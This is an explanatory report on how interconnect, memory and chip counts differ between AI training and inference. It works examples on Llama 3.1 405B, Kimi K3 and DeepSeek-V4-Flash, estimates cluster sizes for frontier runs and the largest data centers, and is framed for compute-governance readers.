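# Interconnect and cluster scale in AI training and inference

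## What do AI chips compute, and how are they linked?

Interconnect is the hardware that carries data between chips in a computer system. It includes the links inside a server, the cables and switches between servers, and the optical fiber between buildings. The largest AI models are too big for one chip to hold, and training them on one chip would take thousands of years. Developers therefore use interconnect to join chips into clusters, which range from a single server with eight chips to data centers with tens of thousands or more. The chips are accelerators, which are processors built for AI arithmetic. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

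A cluster can be used for training, which adjusts a model's parameters from data, or for inference, also called serving, which runs the finished model on users' inputs. Much of the arithmetic is the same, but training and inference put very different loads on the interconnect. People who draft AI laws and treaties are interested in this difference because it might let an outsider tell from the wiring whether a data center is for training or inference.

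### Training and inference

A large language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, whose layout Meta has published in unusual detail, has 405 billion of them. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su et al., 2026) puts Kimi K3, a more recent Chinese model, at 2.8 trillion.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a row of numbers (16,384 of them in Llama 3.1 405B) and passes that row through a stack of layers (126 in the same model). Each layer combines the row with some of the parameters and with information from earlier tokens, then outputs a new row. These intermediate rows are called activations. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The computation from input to prediction is called the forward pass. Nearly all of it is multiplication and addition,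 and each of these operations on decimal numbers counts as one FLOP. Chip makers rate their products in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s.

Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model and compare its predictions with the tokens that actually came next. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse order and computes, for every parameter, how the error would change if that parameter were slightly larger. These values form the gradient, which has one number per parameter and is therefore about as large as the model. Finally, the update shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. If a parameter is 0.500, its gradient is 0.2 and the step size is 0.01, the simplest update rule gives 0.500 − 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.498. The next training step uses the new values, so it cannot begin until the update is complete.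 A large run takes hundreds of thousands of these steps.

Inference needs only the forward pass, so it computes no gradients and leaves the parameters unchanged. In the first phase, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass, since all of its tokens are available from the start. In the second phase, decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, with a new forward pass for each, because each token depends on the ones before it. To avoid repeating work on earlier tokens, the chips keep intermediate results for them in memory, in the key-value (KV) cache. This cache grows with the length of the conversation.

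Prefill does a lot of arithmetic with each parameter that a chip fetches from memory. Decode has to fetch parameters again for every new token and does little arithmetic with them, so memory speed often limits it. Operators reduce this problem by decoding for many users at once, so that one fetch serves several users.

### Bandwidth, latency and units

Bandwidth is the amount of data that a link carries per second. Latency is the delay that every message suffers, however small it is. Xu and colleagues combine the two in a simple estimate:

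time ≈ (number of rounds × latency per round) + (data sent ÷ bandwidth)

Whether a transfer between chips depends more on latency or bandwidth is determined by the size of the message. In Llama 3.1 405B, the row of numbers for one token takes up about 33 kilobytes, at two bytes per number. On a link with a bandwidth of 100 gigabytes per second and an assumed latency of 5 microseconds, sending that row takes 5 microseconds of latency and a third of a microsecond of transfer, so ten times the bandwidth would save almost no time. The rows for 8,192 tokens come to 268 megabytes and take about 2,700 microseconds to transfer, which makes the latency negligible. Training and the prefill of long prompts send large messages like this, so they depend mainly on bandwidth. Decode sends very many small messages and depends more on latency.

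Network engineers usually count in bits and memory engineers in bytes, and a byte is eight bits. A network port rated at 800 gigabits per second (800 Gb/s, with a small b) therefore carries 100 gigabytes per second (100 GB/s). The two units are easy to confuse, and NVIDIA printed "GB/s" instead of "Gb/s" for 800-gigabit ports in a table in its technical description of its Rubin chips. NVIDIA's figures for the links between GPUs add up the traffic in both directions, so a GPU with a 3 TB/s connection (a terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes) can send 1.5 TB/s while it receives 1.5 TB/s.

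### The bandwidth ladder

Data moves fastest between a chip and the memory in its own package, and more slowly with every step outward. One example is NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs that is now in full production.

| Rung | What it joins | Bandwidth per GPU | Compared with the rung above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on the chip package | A GPU and its own memory | 19.2 TB/s | – |
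| Scale-up links | The 72 GPUs of one rack | 3 TB/s | 6.4 times slower |
| Scale-out links | Racks across a data center | 0.45 TB/s | 6.7 times slower |
| Links between sites | Separate data centers | 0.005 TB/s (illustration) | 90 times slower |

The first three bandwidths come from NVIDIA. Each GPU's memory is 288 GB of HBM4, a type of high-bandwidth memory. The scale-up network, which NVIDIA sells as NVLink, joins the chips within a server or rack so tightly that software can treat them as one large accelerator. The slower scale-out network joins racks to each other over Ethernet or a similar standard called InfiniBand. A GPU's own memory has about 43 times the bandwidth of the scale-out network.

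NVIDIA first announced bandwidths of 22 TB/s for memory and 3.6 TB/s for NVLink, and these higher figures are still in circulation. The Russian trade outlet ServerNews, in *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026), reported in November that the final specifications are lower for both, while the scale-out figure rose from 0.4 to 0.45 TB/s. Scale-up bandwidth is therefore a little under seven times scale-out bandwidth, down from nine times.

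The bottom rung has no standard value because it depends on how much fiber an operator lays or leases and how many chips share it. The figure in the table assumes two data centers of 40,000 Rubin GPUs each, the number NVIDIA gives for a 100-megawatt site, connected by 1,000 links of 800 Gb/s. Those links carry 100 TB/s in each direction, or 2.5 GB/s per GPU, compared with 225 GB/s per GPU each way on the scale-out network. Even with ten times as many links, each GPU would have only a ninth of its scale-out bandwidth. Distance also adds latency that an operator can't remove by spending more. Light in fiber covers roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a message to a site 1,000 kilometers away takes at least 5 milliseconds.

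### Four collective operations

Chips in a cluster exchange data mostly through collectives, which are operations that involve a whole group of chips. According to AMD's *NCCL/RCCL collective operations guide*, collectives take up a large fraction of the running time of distributed training. The four most important ones can each be illustrated with four chips.

| Operation | | Chip A | Chip B | Chip C | Chip D |
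|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | before | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 |
| | after | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 |
| Reduce-scatter | before | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 |
| | after | 1111 | 2222 | 3333 | 4444 |
| All-gather | before | 1111 | 2222 | 3333 | 4444 |
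| | after | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 |
| All-to-all | before | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 |
| | after | 1, 10, 100, 1000 | 2, 20, 200, 2000 | 3, 30, 300, 3000 | 4, 40, 400, 4000 |

In an all-reduce, each chip starts with its own list, and every chip ends with the sum of all the lists. A reduce-scatter computes the same sum but leaves each chip with only one piece of it. An all-gather starts from such pieces and gives every chip the complete set. As the table shows, a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather has the same result as an all-reduce, and training software often uses the pair instead. In an all-to-all, each chip sends a different piece of its list to each chip in the group, and nothing is summed, so chip A ends with every chip's first piece, chip B with every chip's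 second, and so on.

A collective works only if every chip in the group takes part. NVIDIA's *Collective Operations* warns that if the chips do not all make matching calls, the program may hang, crash or corrupt data. Even when the calls match, a chip that makes its call late can delay the others. The group can be smaller than the whole cluster, and a chip usually belongs to several groups of different sizes.

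### Four ways to divide the work

The collectives a cluster runs depend on how its developers divide the model and the data among the chips. There are four common methods.

Data parallelism gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and a different share of the data. In training, the replicas combine their gradients at every step, typically with an all-reduce, so they all make the same update.

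Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer across a group of chips. Each chip holds a slice of the layer's parameters and computes part of the layer's output. The chips must then combine these partial results within every layer, usually with an all-reduce or a reduce-scatter and all-gather pair.

Pipeline parallelism places different layers on different chips. Each chip sends its activations to the next during the forward pass, and in training the next chip sends back the gradients of those activations.

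Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips, so one all-to-all sends the tokens to the chips that hold their experts and another returns the results.

Large systems combine several of these methods and assign them to links according to bandwidth. Tensor parallelism has the tightest timing. Xu and colleagues consider a case in which Llama 3.1 405B decodes one token every 10 to 25 milliseconds, with a tenth of that time allotted to tensor-parallel communication. With two collectives in each of 126 layers, 252 collectives have to fit into 1 to 2.5 milliseconds, which leaves 4 to 10 microseconds for each. A link to another city is too slow for this, and even the scale-out network has difficulty meeting the limit. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend keeping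 tensor and expert parallelism on the scale-up network wherever possible. Data parallelism has looser timing because the replicas combine their gradients only once per step.

With data parallelism, training needs one large linked machine, while inference mostly does not. Xu and colleagues give an example with 16 chips that form two replicas of eight. In training, the replicas have to exchange gradients at every step, so the 16 chips act as one machine. In inference, each replica can answer its own users without exchanging anything with the other, so the two could be in different buildings. In practice, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 16,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, but has served the finished model from replicas of 16 GPUs each.

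## How many chips does it take to hold a model?

A chip computes quickly only on data in its own memory, so developers have to spread a model that is too big for one chip over several. How many they need depends on whether the chips are used for training or inference. In training, the chips store several extra numbers for every parameter (also called a weight), while in inference they store the parameters and a cache for the current users. Not counting activations and caches, training a model takes between 8 and 32 times as much memory as inference, depending on how much the operator compresses the weights for inference.

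### Training memory

Estimates usually start from 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) calculated in *ZeRO* for mixed-precision training with Adam. Adam is an optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into updates. For each parameter, it keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and uses them to smooth the updates and adjust their size. Mixed-precision training uses 16-bit numbers in the forward and backward passes for speed, but applies the updates to a separate 32-bit copy of the parameters, called the master weights.

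| What the chips store | Bytes per parameter | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for the forward and backward passes | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| Gradient | 2 | 0.81 TB |
| Master weights | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Adam's average of the gradient | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Adam's average of the squared gradient | 4 | 1.62 TB |
| Total | 16 | 6.48 TB |

The master weights are stored in 32 bits because rounding in a 16-bit format would erase small updates. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the closest values to 0.5 are about 0.498 and 0.504. Adding 0.0001 to a weight of 0.5 would therefore round back to 0.5, however often the optimizer repeated the update. The 32-bit copy is precise enough for thousands of such updates to add up.

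The 16 bytes per parameter don't include activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. In training, the chips have to keep these until the backward pass uses them, whereas in inference they can discard most of a layer's results as soon as the next layer has used them. GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, takes up 3 GB as a finished model. Rajbhandari and colleagues put its training state at 24 GB and its activations at another 60 GB for a batch of 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens each. Developers can store only some of the activations and recompute the rest during the backward pass, which cut the memory for GPT-2's activations to about 8 GB but increased computation by 33%. Even if the chips store only one 33-kilobyte row per layer for each token, Llama 3.1 405B needs 34 GB for the activations of a single text of 8,192 tokens.

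Adding chips does not solve the problem by itself. In plain data parallelism, every chip holds the full 16 bytes for every parameter, so GPUs with 32 GB ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters, no matter how many a developer had. The ZeRO method gives each chip only a share of the weights, gradients and optimizer data, and the chips fetch the rest from each other as needed. For a model of 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, this reduces the data stored on each GPU from 120 GB to 1.9 GB but increases communication by 50%.

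Divided up like this, the 6.48 TB for Llama 3.1 405B would exactly fill 81 chips of 80 GB, the memory of an H100. A real run needs more, since 81 chips leave no room for activations or temporary buffers. Some memory is also wasted in gaps too small to use, and Rajbhandari and colleagues saw extreme cases in which training failed with over 30% of the memory still free. Meta's cluster of more than 16,000 H100s was about 200 times this minimum, so memory can't explain its size.

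Newer training recipes need fewer bytes per parameter. DeepSeek-AI (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4* that it trained its V4 models with Muon, an optimizer that keeps one running average per parameter where Adam keeps two. This reduces the total to about 12 bytes if everything else is unchanged. Adam needs 11 if the chips store the working weights in 8 bits and both averages in 16 bits (1 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 2).

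Lower precision can reduce both peak memory and training time. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion parameters reached a peak of 103.40 GiB (111 GB) in BF16. Using lower precision in both the attention layers and the experts reduced that peak and made training about 21% faster. The timed part of each run lasted only ten steps, which is enough to measure speed but not to show whether the model would end up as good.

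The master weights are harder to shrink because of the rounding problem, even for models that developers release with 4-bit weights. Developers often prepare these models with quantization-aware training, in which the forward pass uses weights rounded to 4 bits so that the updates can compensate for the rounding errors. The optimizer normally still updates a more precise copy. A 4-bit model can therefore take half a byte per parameter to serve and more than ten bytes per parameter to train.

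### Serving memory

The size of a served model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Operators can reduce the bits per weight by quantization, which rounds the weights to a coarser format. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB at 16 bits, 405 GB at 8 bits and about 203 GB at 4 bits. Quantization also speeds up decode, because the chips fetch fewer bytes for each token, but the answers get worse if the rounding is too coarse.

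The KV cache comes on top. For a standard model its size is:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 counts the two lists of numbers the model stores for each token, a key and a value. When processing later tokens, the model uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to read information from them. A head is one of several lookups that a layer makes in parallel. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so at two bytes per number it needs 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, about half a megabyte, for every token. A conversation of 8,192 tokens takes 4.2 GB.

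With many users, the cache can take more memory than the weights. *TD-Pipe* gives the example of Llama-30B, where 400 requests of 300 tokens each need about 178 GB of cache, roughly three times the memory its weights take at 16 bits. Llama-30B is an older model that stores more per token despite its smaller size.

A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory. The 16-bit weights of Llama 3.1 405B do not fit, so Meta spread them over 16 GPUs in two servers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Eleven GPUs would have been enough for the weights alone, but operators mostly use whole servers, and the model's layers divide more evenly among 8 or 16 GPUs. At 8 bits, the weights fit on one server and leave 235 GB free, enough for about 55 conversations of 8,192 tokens, or somewhat fewer because some of that space is needed for working memory.

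### Why tensor parallelism stays on the fastest links

Meta used pipeline parallelism between its two servers, so one ran the first part of the model and the other ran the rest. Within each server, it used tensor parallelism.

These methods differ greatly in how often the chips exchange data. Tensor parallelism takes 252 collectives per forward pass in Llama 3.1 405B, whereas the pipeline split needs only one transfer, from the first server to the second. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the activations at any one point in the model come to 134 MB, which is all the pipeline sends between the servers. Tensor parallelism across both servers would combine that amount 252 times, or 34 GB in total, over links much slower than NVLink.

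When Rajbhandari and colleagues used tensor parallelism to train a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers of NVIDIA V100 GPUs, each GPU reached less than 5% of its peak speed.

In pipeline parallelism, some chips sit idle while they wait for work from others. This is a major concern in training, where every step ends with a backward pass through the whole pipeline. Inference has no backward pass, so a server can start on the next piece of work as soon as it has passed on the last one. Meta found that splitting each batch in two increased throughput in both prefill and decode.

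In newer systems, the fast links extend beyond a single server. Each GPU in NVIDIA's GB300 rack has 900 GB/s over NVLink and 100 GB/s over InfiniBand, according to *ROOFLANG* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), and NVLink joins all 72 GPUs in the rack. A tensor-parallel group can therefore include several servers, provided they are in the same rack. For example, *Kimi K3*, vLLM's guide to running that model with its open-source serving program, includes a tensor-parallel group of 16 GPUs on four trays of a GB200 rack. Each tray is a separate computer with four GPUs, but NVLink connects all 16 GPUs.

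### A 2.8-trillion-parameter model on a current rack

Kimi K3 has almost seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. Its developer, Moonshot AI, used quantization-aware training from the fine-tuning stage onward and released the weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, according to the model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. At exactly 4 bits each, 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1.4 TB, but the released files total about 1.56 TB, partly because MXFP4 stores an extra 8-bit scale factor for every 32 weights. Moonshot also left some parts of the model unquantized, including the attention layers and the experts that every token passes through, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*.

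The table gives the minimum number of chips for each model, with no allowance for activations or caches. The 288 GB chips could be GB300 GPUs or the newer Rubin GPUs.

| What the chips hold | Llama 3.1 405B | Chips of 80 GB | Kimi K3 | Chips of 288 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training state, 16 bytes per parameter | 6.48 TB | 81 | 44.8 TB | 156 |
| Training state, 12 bytes per parameter | 4.86 TB | 61 | 33.6 TB | 117 |
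| Weights at 16 bits | 0.81 TB | 11 | 5.6 TB | 20 |
| Weights at 8 bits | 0.41 TB | 6 | 2.8 TB | 10 |
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.20 TB | 3 | 1.56 TB (as released) | 6 |

Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a variant of Muon, so the 12-byte row is probably closer to what it used. A rack of 72 such GPUs has 20.7 TB of memory, so the training state would fill more than one and a half racks at 12 bytes per parameter and more than two at 16.

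For serving, six GPUs would hold the weights, but vLLM's stated minimum is eight GB300s. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says that the model "can barely fit" on one server with eight B300s, which also have 288 GB each. The model needs at least 16 GPUs of the previous generation, the B200. Eight B200s have about 1.44 TB in total, slightly less than the weights, so the operator has to double the number, as Meta did with Llama on H100s.

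Eight B300s have about 740 GB left after loading the weights. Yang and colleagues calculate that a Kimi K3 request with 64,000 tokens of context needs only about 1.1 GB of cache, because most of the model's layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of an entry for every token. Llama 3.1 405B would need about 30 times as much. However, tensor parallelism can force every chip to store a copy of the same cache entries, which uses up the free space much faster. The vLLM developers therefore recommend tensor parallelism for fast responses to individual users but warn that it lowers total throughput.

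The model needs at least eight chips to run, but the most economical number can be much higher. A rack of 72 GPUs can hold nine eight-GPU replicas, but Moonshot recommends deployments of 64 or more accelerators, which can serve many users more efficiently by spreading the experts over more chips.

### Why replicas can work alone

Inference does not change the parameters, so two replicas of a model stay identical without communicating. The KV cache changes during a conversation, but only the chips working on that conversation need it. Training replicas would diverge after the first step if they did not combine their gradients, which total 810 GB per replica for Llama 3.1 405B.

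An operator can therefore serve more users by adding replicas and a router, a program that assigns each request to one of the replicas. Ten minimum-size replicas of Kimi K3 need 80 GPUs, and each replica could be in a different city. If one replica fails, the other nine can keep working.

Even when operators split the work between servers, they can add capacity without fast connections among all of them. In one vLLM setup for AMD hardware, one server handles prefill and sends the KV cache to a second server for decode. To increase capacity, the operator starts more decode servers, which the instructions describe as "router-balanced replicas, not a cross-node TP group". The prefill server needs a fast connection to each decode server, but the decode servers do not need one to each other.

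Replicas do have to receive new weights whenever the developer releases a new version. The transfer is large but rare. Sending Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of weights over an ordinary 10 Gb/s connection would take about 21 minutes.

### One server with eight older AMD devices

A replica can also run on hardware that is several years old. In September 2026, Huang (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*, served a model with 284 billion parameters from a single machine with four AMD MI250 accelerators, which date from 2021. Each MI250 contains two processors that software treats as separate devices, so the machine had eight devices with about 64 GiB (69 GB) of memory each. Huang also had to adapt the software to run without an RDMA network card, which normally links servers in an AI cluster.

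DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 13 billion of its parameters for each token. Its experts have 4-bit weights, and most of its other weights are 8-bit. If all the weights were 4-bit, they would take 142 GB. The actual total is somewhat higher but still well below the eight devices' combined 550 GB of memory. In an earlier setup, Huang ran the model on only four of them. The MI250 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so the software has to convert the expert weights at run time.

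All eight devices worked as one tensor-parallel replica. Huang measured these speeds:

| Test | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Decode, one request | 88.63 |
| Decode, 32 requests at once | 1,041.78 |
| Decode, 64 requests at once | 1,327.10 |
| Prefill, 16 requests with prompts of about 8,000 tokens | 10,413.87 |

With 64 requests, each user received about 21 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. The decode figures cover only the periods when all requests were producing output. Over the whole test, including the time to read the prompts and finish the last answers, the combined rate with 64 requests was 830 tokens per second. The decode tests used short prompts of about 512 tokens. Huang reserved space for a cache of about a million tokens but did not test the system with that cache full.

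The links between the devices mattered even inside this one machine. In the earlier work with four devices, the largest jump in decode speed, from about 26 to 60 tokens per second, came with a custom all-reduce that had lower latency than AMD's standard one. Other parts of the software also changed between these measurements, so the all-reduce may not account for the whole gain.

Training the same model with 16 bytes per parameter would take 4.5 TB before activations, which would fill 67 of these devices, or nine such machines with fast links between them. Serving the model from the one machine takes very little outside bandwidth. At four bytes per token, its 1,327 output tokens per second amount to about 5 kilobytes per second, and prompts arriving at the full prefill speed add about 42 kilobytes per second. A home internet connection could carry this traffic, even with web protocol overhead.

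## How many chips does a frontier training run need?

The training state of Llama 3.1 405B would just fit on 81 H100s, but they would take about 38 years to train the model. Meta's 16,384 H100s could do it in about ten weeks. The number of chips in a large training run therefore depends mostly on how much arithmetic the run takes and how soon the developer wants it finished.

### The sizing rule

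The amount of arithmetic depends on the size of the model and the amount of text:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

In the forward pass, the chips multiply each parameter by a number from the token's row and add the result to a running sum, so each token takes two FLOP per parameter. The backward pass takes about four because it needs two calculations of that size, one to produce the gradient for the layer's parameters and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. This count leaves out some smaller items, such as comparing each token with earlier ones, which takes more work in long texts.

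A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model, has 284 billion parameters, but only about 13 billion are active, so each training token takes about 78 billion FLOP. A model of the same size that used all its parameters would take 1.7 trillion. The mixture-of-experts design doesn't save memory, because the chips still have to hold all 284 billion parameters.

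Dividing the total by the work that one chip does during the run gives the number of chips:

chips ≈ training compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the arithmetic in the first formula. Chips lose the rest when they wait for data from memory or other chips, or when they recompute activations they did not store. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta measured 43% on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384, so doubling the number of chips did not quite double the speed. Utilization fell to 38% when Meta trained the model on much longer texts. Developers rarely publish this figure for their largest models, so 40% is an assumption for newer runs.

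Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization, 16,384 H100s would do 6.5 × 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per second and finish in 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days.

The real run probably took somewhat longer, because the formula assumes that every chip works without a break. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), Meta counted 419 hardware failures in one 54-day stretch of the run, or about one every three hours.

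### A run on 2026 hardware

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 13 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. A chip in NVIDIA's GB200 rack has a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. To do that amount of training in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilization, a developer would need:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 64,000 chips

Epoch's highest estimate of training compute is now for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch's figures, lists it at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With the other assumptions unchanged, a training run of that size needs about 121,000 chips. The table shows how the number of chips changes when one or two of the assumptions change.

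| Assumptions for 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| GB200 chips, 100 days, 40% utilization, 16-bit arithmetic | 121,000 |
| 50 days | 242,000 |
| 200 days | 60,000 |
| 30% utilization | 161,000 |
| 50% utilization | 97,000 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 60,000 |
| 8-bit arithmetic and 30% utilization | 81,000 |
| H100s in place of GB200 chips | 275,000 |

The 8-bit peak of these chips is twice their 16-bit peak, but the memory and the network do not get faster, so utilization can drop and offset part of the gain. Epoch's database counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so the compute estimate alone does not show which of these rows is closest to the real run.

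The compute estimate may be further off than any of these assumptions. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch gives each model one of three confidence labels, meaning the estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 3, 10 or 31. Even with the best label, the range for GPT-6 Astra would be 40,000 to 360,000 chips. For some models, Epoch calculates the compute from reports about the hardware, so the sizing rule only gives back the number of chips used in the estimate. The estimates also include fine-tuning, which a developer can do at another time and on other chips, so the main run may have needed fewer than 121,000 chips.

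Some frontier models take far less compute. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the training that follows the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum post. At that level, a 100-day run would need only 13,000 GB200 chips, fewer than Meta used for Llama in 2024. One reply to the post noted that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them.

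### Why developers don't train for longer

A developer could train the same model on half as many chips by taking twice as long. But chips and training methods improve in the meantime and budgets grow, so a competitor who starts later can overtake a very long run. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates how long a run can last before it would be better to start later.

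They consider a developer with a fixed deadline who has to decide when to buy chips and start. Waiting one day takes 1% off a 100-day run, so it pays only if the chips get more than 1% better in that day. More generally, if the compute that a dollar buys grows at a rate g, a run of length L that ends at the deadline delivers compute in proportion to L × e^(−gL). This is largest when L = 1/g. When software and spending grow too, their rates are added to the sum:

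longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)

The rates in this formula are natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. Rahman applies it to recent growth.

| | Growth per year | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed per dollar | 1.37 times | 0.31 |
| Efficiency of training methods | 3 times | 1.10 |
| Spending on frontier training | 3.5 times | 1.25 |
| Sum | | 2.67 |

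The result is 1 ÷ 2.67 = 0.375 years, or about 4.5 months. With the slower growth rates of 2022, Sevilla and colleagues got 6.5 months. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would need 88,000 GB200 chips to finish in 4.5 months.

Whether spending belongs in the sum is debatable. Epoch AI left it out in a later update, arguing that developers can add newly bought chips during a run, so a growing budget gives them little reason to wait. This raises the limit to 8.6 months (90% confidence interval: 6.1 to 14.2 months) and reduces the chips needed for the same run to about 46,000.

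Neither figure is a hard limit, because the curve is fairly flat around its peak. If the best length is 4.5 months, a 100-day run loses only about 4% of the achievable compute (adjusted for better training methods), and a nine-month run loses about 26%.

Developers may not plan this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, from a 2023 mentorship program between Epoch and students at Harvard, draws on correspondence with people around the open research group EleutherAI. They and other researchers generally did not try to get the most compute per dollar, and gave little thought to waiting for better hardware. Sevilla and colleagues had expected this objection and argued that many labs start runs at different times, so the lab whose run happens to be closest to the best length will end up with the largest model. The critique accepted the upper limits as plausible but rejected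 the model used to derive them.

Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Epoch expects them to reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate, either at one site or across several.

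The limit also depends on how fast hardware, software and spending grow. Rahman considers a treaty that slows growth to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, and the formula then gives a limit of 740 days. In that time, about 16,000 GB200 chips could do as much training computation as Epoch estimates for GPT-6 Astra. So a treaty that slowed AI progress would also make long runs on smaller clusters more attractive, and inspectors could miss these clusters if they are looking for large ones.

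### The largest sites

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. Because the sites use different chips, it converts each site's capacity to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing speed. An NVIDIA B200 or B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76.

The table lists the top five sites in Epoch AI's ranking and Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. The last column shows how long each site would take to do 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization if all its chips could work on a single run.

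| Site | Owner of the chips or site | H100-equivalents | Days for 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 19 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 27 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 34 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 36 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 36 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 339 |

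Under the same assumptions, Colossus 2 could repeat the full training run of Llama 3.1 405B in about 18 hours. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In September 2024, the largest site was Colossus 1, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment on and around the buildings. They took blurred, colored "ghosts" of the cooling fans in one image as a sign that the fans were turning. They then converted power to computing speed using estimates of which chips Huawei was selling when each building opened. Every step adds uncertainty, and their 90% confidence interval for computing speed runs from 36,000 to 141,000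 H100-equivalents.

Their article puts Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which matches the 1,112,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) listed in August. Horinger's share is about 5.5% using the newer figure of 1,475,000. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), another building should start operating in late December and bring Horinger to 104,000 H100-equivalents, which would return its share to 7%.

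The number of chips accounts for only part of the fourteenfold gap between Colossus 2 and Horinger. Horinger has about 113,000 Ascend chips in operation, while Colossus 2 had about 440,000 NVIDIA chips in August, about four times as many. The rest of the gap comes from chip speed, since the average NVIDIA chip at Colossus 2 is about 3.5 times as fast as the average Ascend chip at Horinger.

Even so, Horinger has enough computing speed for a serious training run. If all its chips could work together at 40% utilization, they could do 10²⁶ FLOP, Anthropic's upper figure for most of its 2026 models, in about 36 days. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take about 11 months, longer than Epoch's 8.6-month limit.

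### Chips on a site and chips in one run

These times are hypothetical, because a site may not be one cluster. Epoch counts nearby buildings, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, as one data center if they have the same hardware owner or operator, but the buildings "may or may not be networked together". The owner can also divide the chips among experiments, training and serving, or rent them to other companies.

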